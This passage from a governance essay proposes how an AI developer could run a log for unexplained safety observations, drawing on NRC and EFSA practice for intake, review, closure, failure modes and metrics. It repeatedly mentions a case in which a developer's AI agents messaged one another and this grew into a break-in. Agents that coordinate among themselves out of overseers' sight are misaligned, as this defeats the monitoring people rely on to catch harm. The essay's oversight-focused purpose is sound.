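Any employee or contractor should be able to add an entry without a manager's approval. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends reporting channels that take little effort and protected routes for escalating a concern. The NRC's programme normally does not accept issues from people who need confidentiality, but an AI developer should accept anonymous entries, because the person who notices a problem may work for the manager who wants to release the model. Anonymous entries are harder to follow up, so the form could give reporters a code they can use to answer questions later.

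Outsiders need a public form, and somebody should acknowledge each submission within, say, a week. OpenAI already receives reports of possible safety incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and staff decide whether each one counts as an AI safety incident. The log would be a good place for reports that don't count as incidents but that nobody can explain.

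OpenAI names seven groups or officeholders who may propose changes to its framework for legal duties, including its Safety Advisory Group and its general counsel. That limit is reasonable for amending a policy, but an observation log should be open to far more people.

A small group should review new entries every week and the whole log every month. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and reviews the framework at least once a year. Those intervals suit finished documents, but the log needs shorter ones because the agents' messages went from a curiosity to a break-in within about two months.

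The group needs at least one member whose job doesn't depend on the release date, preferably someone from outside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees and how to resolve disputes. Assessors like these could read the log and ask staff what is missing from it.

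Members should rate each entry alone before they discuss it. EFSA's network of national experts tried live polling on draft criteria such as novelty, likelihood and reliability of evidence. EFSA's *Minutes of the 34th meeting* (2025) warn that seeing the results before voting ends may bias people.

A developer can also tie the review to decisions it has to make anyway. OpenAI believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If that documentation had to include all open risk-register entries about the model, whoever approved the run would at least have seen them.

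### Moving, merging and closing entries

Reviewers need rules for each way an entry can leave the log:

- **Move it to a tracked category** when somebody can describe a credible route to severe harm and test for it. If the route is credible but no test exists, send the entry to senior leaders, who can pay for a test or restrict the model in the meantime.
- **Merge it** with another entry only if both describe the same event and need the same safeguard. Keep the earlier first-signal date and the number of reports.
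- **Transfer it** only when the new owner accepts it in writing.
- **Close it** when somebody has shown it to be harmless, a safeguard has dealt with it, the product no longer exists, or the reviewers judge further work not worth the cost. Record the reason, who decided, and what would reopen the entry.
- **Renew it** once, if a new observation is due by a stated date. A second renewal needs a senior leader's signature.

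The Frontier Model Forum suggests four features for judging whether a newly identified risk belongs in a developer's framework: what the model adds beyond existing tools, the scale of the harm, a credible route to it, and whether it would be sudden or irreversible. These are sensible tests for moving a risk from the log into the framework, but they would be bad tests for keeping it in the log, since the agents' messages would have failed most of them in May.

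A new finding can also change the estimates for risks already on the list. Stelling and colleagues recommended checking all the other risk models whenever a finding may be novel. For example, a developer who learns that agents cooperate should reconsider every safeguard that assumes they don't.

The rule on transfers follows the NRC, where the receiving office accepts responsibility in a memorandum. EFSA's experts concluded that the Oropouche virus, which midges and mosquitoes spread, was outside EFSA's remit and should go to the EU's disease control agency. An AI developer might likewise need to pass an entry to a cloud provider or a government laboratory, and should keep it open until somebody there accepts it. EFSA labels some finished entries in its list of signals "concluded because actions implemented" (EFSA, 2026), which is more informative than "closed".

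### How the log can go wrong

Some entries may stay in the log without ever progressing. The NRC had an open issue about debris that might block the filters of a reactor's emergency cooling system. It considered the issue "nearly-resolved" in September 1996 but didn't close it until July 2019, almost 23 years later. A label like "nearly resolved" can make an old entry seem on track, so reviewers should sort the log by age and by number of renewals.

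A waiting category can also grow to hold most of the log. *2025 EFSA Annual Report* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 topics that EFSA's expert networks assessed in depth. The networks judged four to be emerging risks and four not to be, and left the other 17 (68%) at "further information needed".

That share isn't necessarily a failure, because early evidence is often limited. It matters more whether new information is expected. EFSA's experts expected results from a large Belgian study of *Klebsiella* bacteria, and they expected other national findings on arsenic in plant-based foods in 2027. For chloropicrin, a banned fumigant, they suggested continued vigilance and monitoring. No particular result would settle that entry, so it could stay open indefinitely.

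Staff may also use the waiting category to put off dealing with awkward findings. Suppose reviewers put 30% of findings there in most months but 70% in the month before a release. The increase may have an innocent cause, such as many hurried reports, but an auditor should read that month's entries and interview the people who reported them.

A vague entry such as "Agents may behave unexpectedly" would fit almost any future incident, so it doesn't help anyone prepare for one, but it can later look like a correct prediction. A reviewer can catch such an entry by giving it to a colleague who wasn't involved and asking what observation would close it. If the colleague can't answer, the entry goes back to its owner.

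The worst misuse of the term "unknown unknown" comes after an accident, when managers apply it to a neglected warning. A reader responding to Browning complained that the term had become "a free pass" for people who give up when the thinking gets too hard. Recording the date of the first signal makes this excuse harder to use, provided nobody can alter the date. The log should therefore keep every earlier version of an entry, along with the name of whoever made each change.

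### Checking whether the log works

The most direct measure of a risk log is the share of incidents that somebody had logged beforehand. If a developer had 30 incidents in a year and 12 matched an earlier entry, the share is 40%. The other 18 need to be sorted by whether anybody had noticed a sign beforehand. If somebody had in 10 of them, the developer has a reporting problem, which more brainstorming won't fix. Someone outside the team should do the matching, because the team could raise the share by accepting loose matches instead of improving the log.

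Another useful measure is the time from first signal to decision. The count should start at the first signal because a warning may sit in somebody's inbox for months before anyone logs it. OpenAI connected its tests to the breach 69 days after the first message between its agents on 12 May.

Measures of review time have to include open entries as well as decided ones. Reviewers might decide eight of a log's 20 entries within a month and leave the other 12 open for two years. The median for decided entries would then be under a month, which looks excellent, but the median time open across all 20 would be two years.

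Three more figures are cheap to collect:

- the share of entries past their deadline;
- the number of incidents that matched a closed entry, since these may show that reviewers close entries too easily;
- the staff hours spent on the log, which the NRC did not monitor.

Bonuses should not be tied to any of these measures. A team can shorten its decision time by closing every entry, or make it more likely that each incident was logged beforehand by writing hundreds of vague entries.

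### Whether vague risks take attention from severe ones

The main objection to investigating odd observations is that the same people could be working on the risks from biological weapons or cyberattacks instead. The reader who complained to Browning about the "free pass" also pointed out that there could be masses of things nobody knows about, and asked where the search should stop. One answer is the NRC's fifth criterion, which keeps long research projects out of the register.

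A fixed time budget is a gentler way to limit the work. Suppose a developer has 50 safety staff who each work 1,600 hours a year, and allocates 2% of their time to the log. That is 1,600 hours a year, or one full-time person. If 100 entries arrive in a year and each needs a four-hour first look, those take 400 hours. A monthly two-hour meeting of five people takes another 120. The remaining 1,080 hours are enough for 13 investigations of 80 hours each, so most entries will get only a first look and an expiry date.

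The cap might exclude a fourteenth investigation that would have been important, and a budget for staff hours doesn't cover the cost of pausing a test or delaying a release. An entry that reaches its escalation event should therefore draw on the ordinary safety budget, where it competes openly with the known risks for funding.

Browning compares deciding how much effort to spend with deciding how much insurance to buy, which depends on how likely trouble is and how well the organisation could absorb it. It may make sense to stop if a reasonable search finds nothing, and to go further if it keeps finding risks. A developer could start by setting the effort at 2% and revise the figure each year, though one quiet year is little evidence that the log is useless.

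The objection is weak against recording and assigning observations that staff have already made. OpenAI's team had already noticed the agents' messages, so an entry would have taken perhaps an hour. The objection is much stronger against long research. The NRC spent more than six years on the arcing-fault issue and introduced no new requirements, which a critic could fairly call a poor result for the effort, but the work did raise the estimated risk at one plant about 67-fold. An expiry date would have made managers consider, well before 2021, whether they already knew enough to decide, although it would not have settled which view was right.
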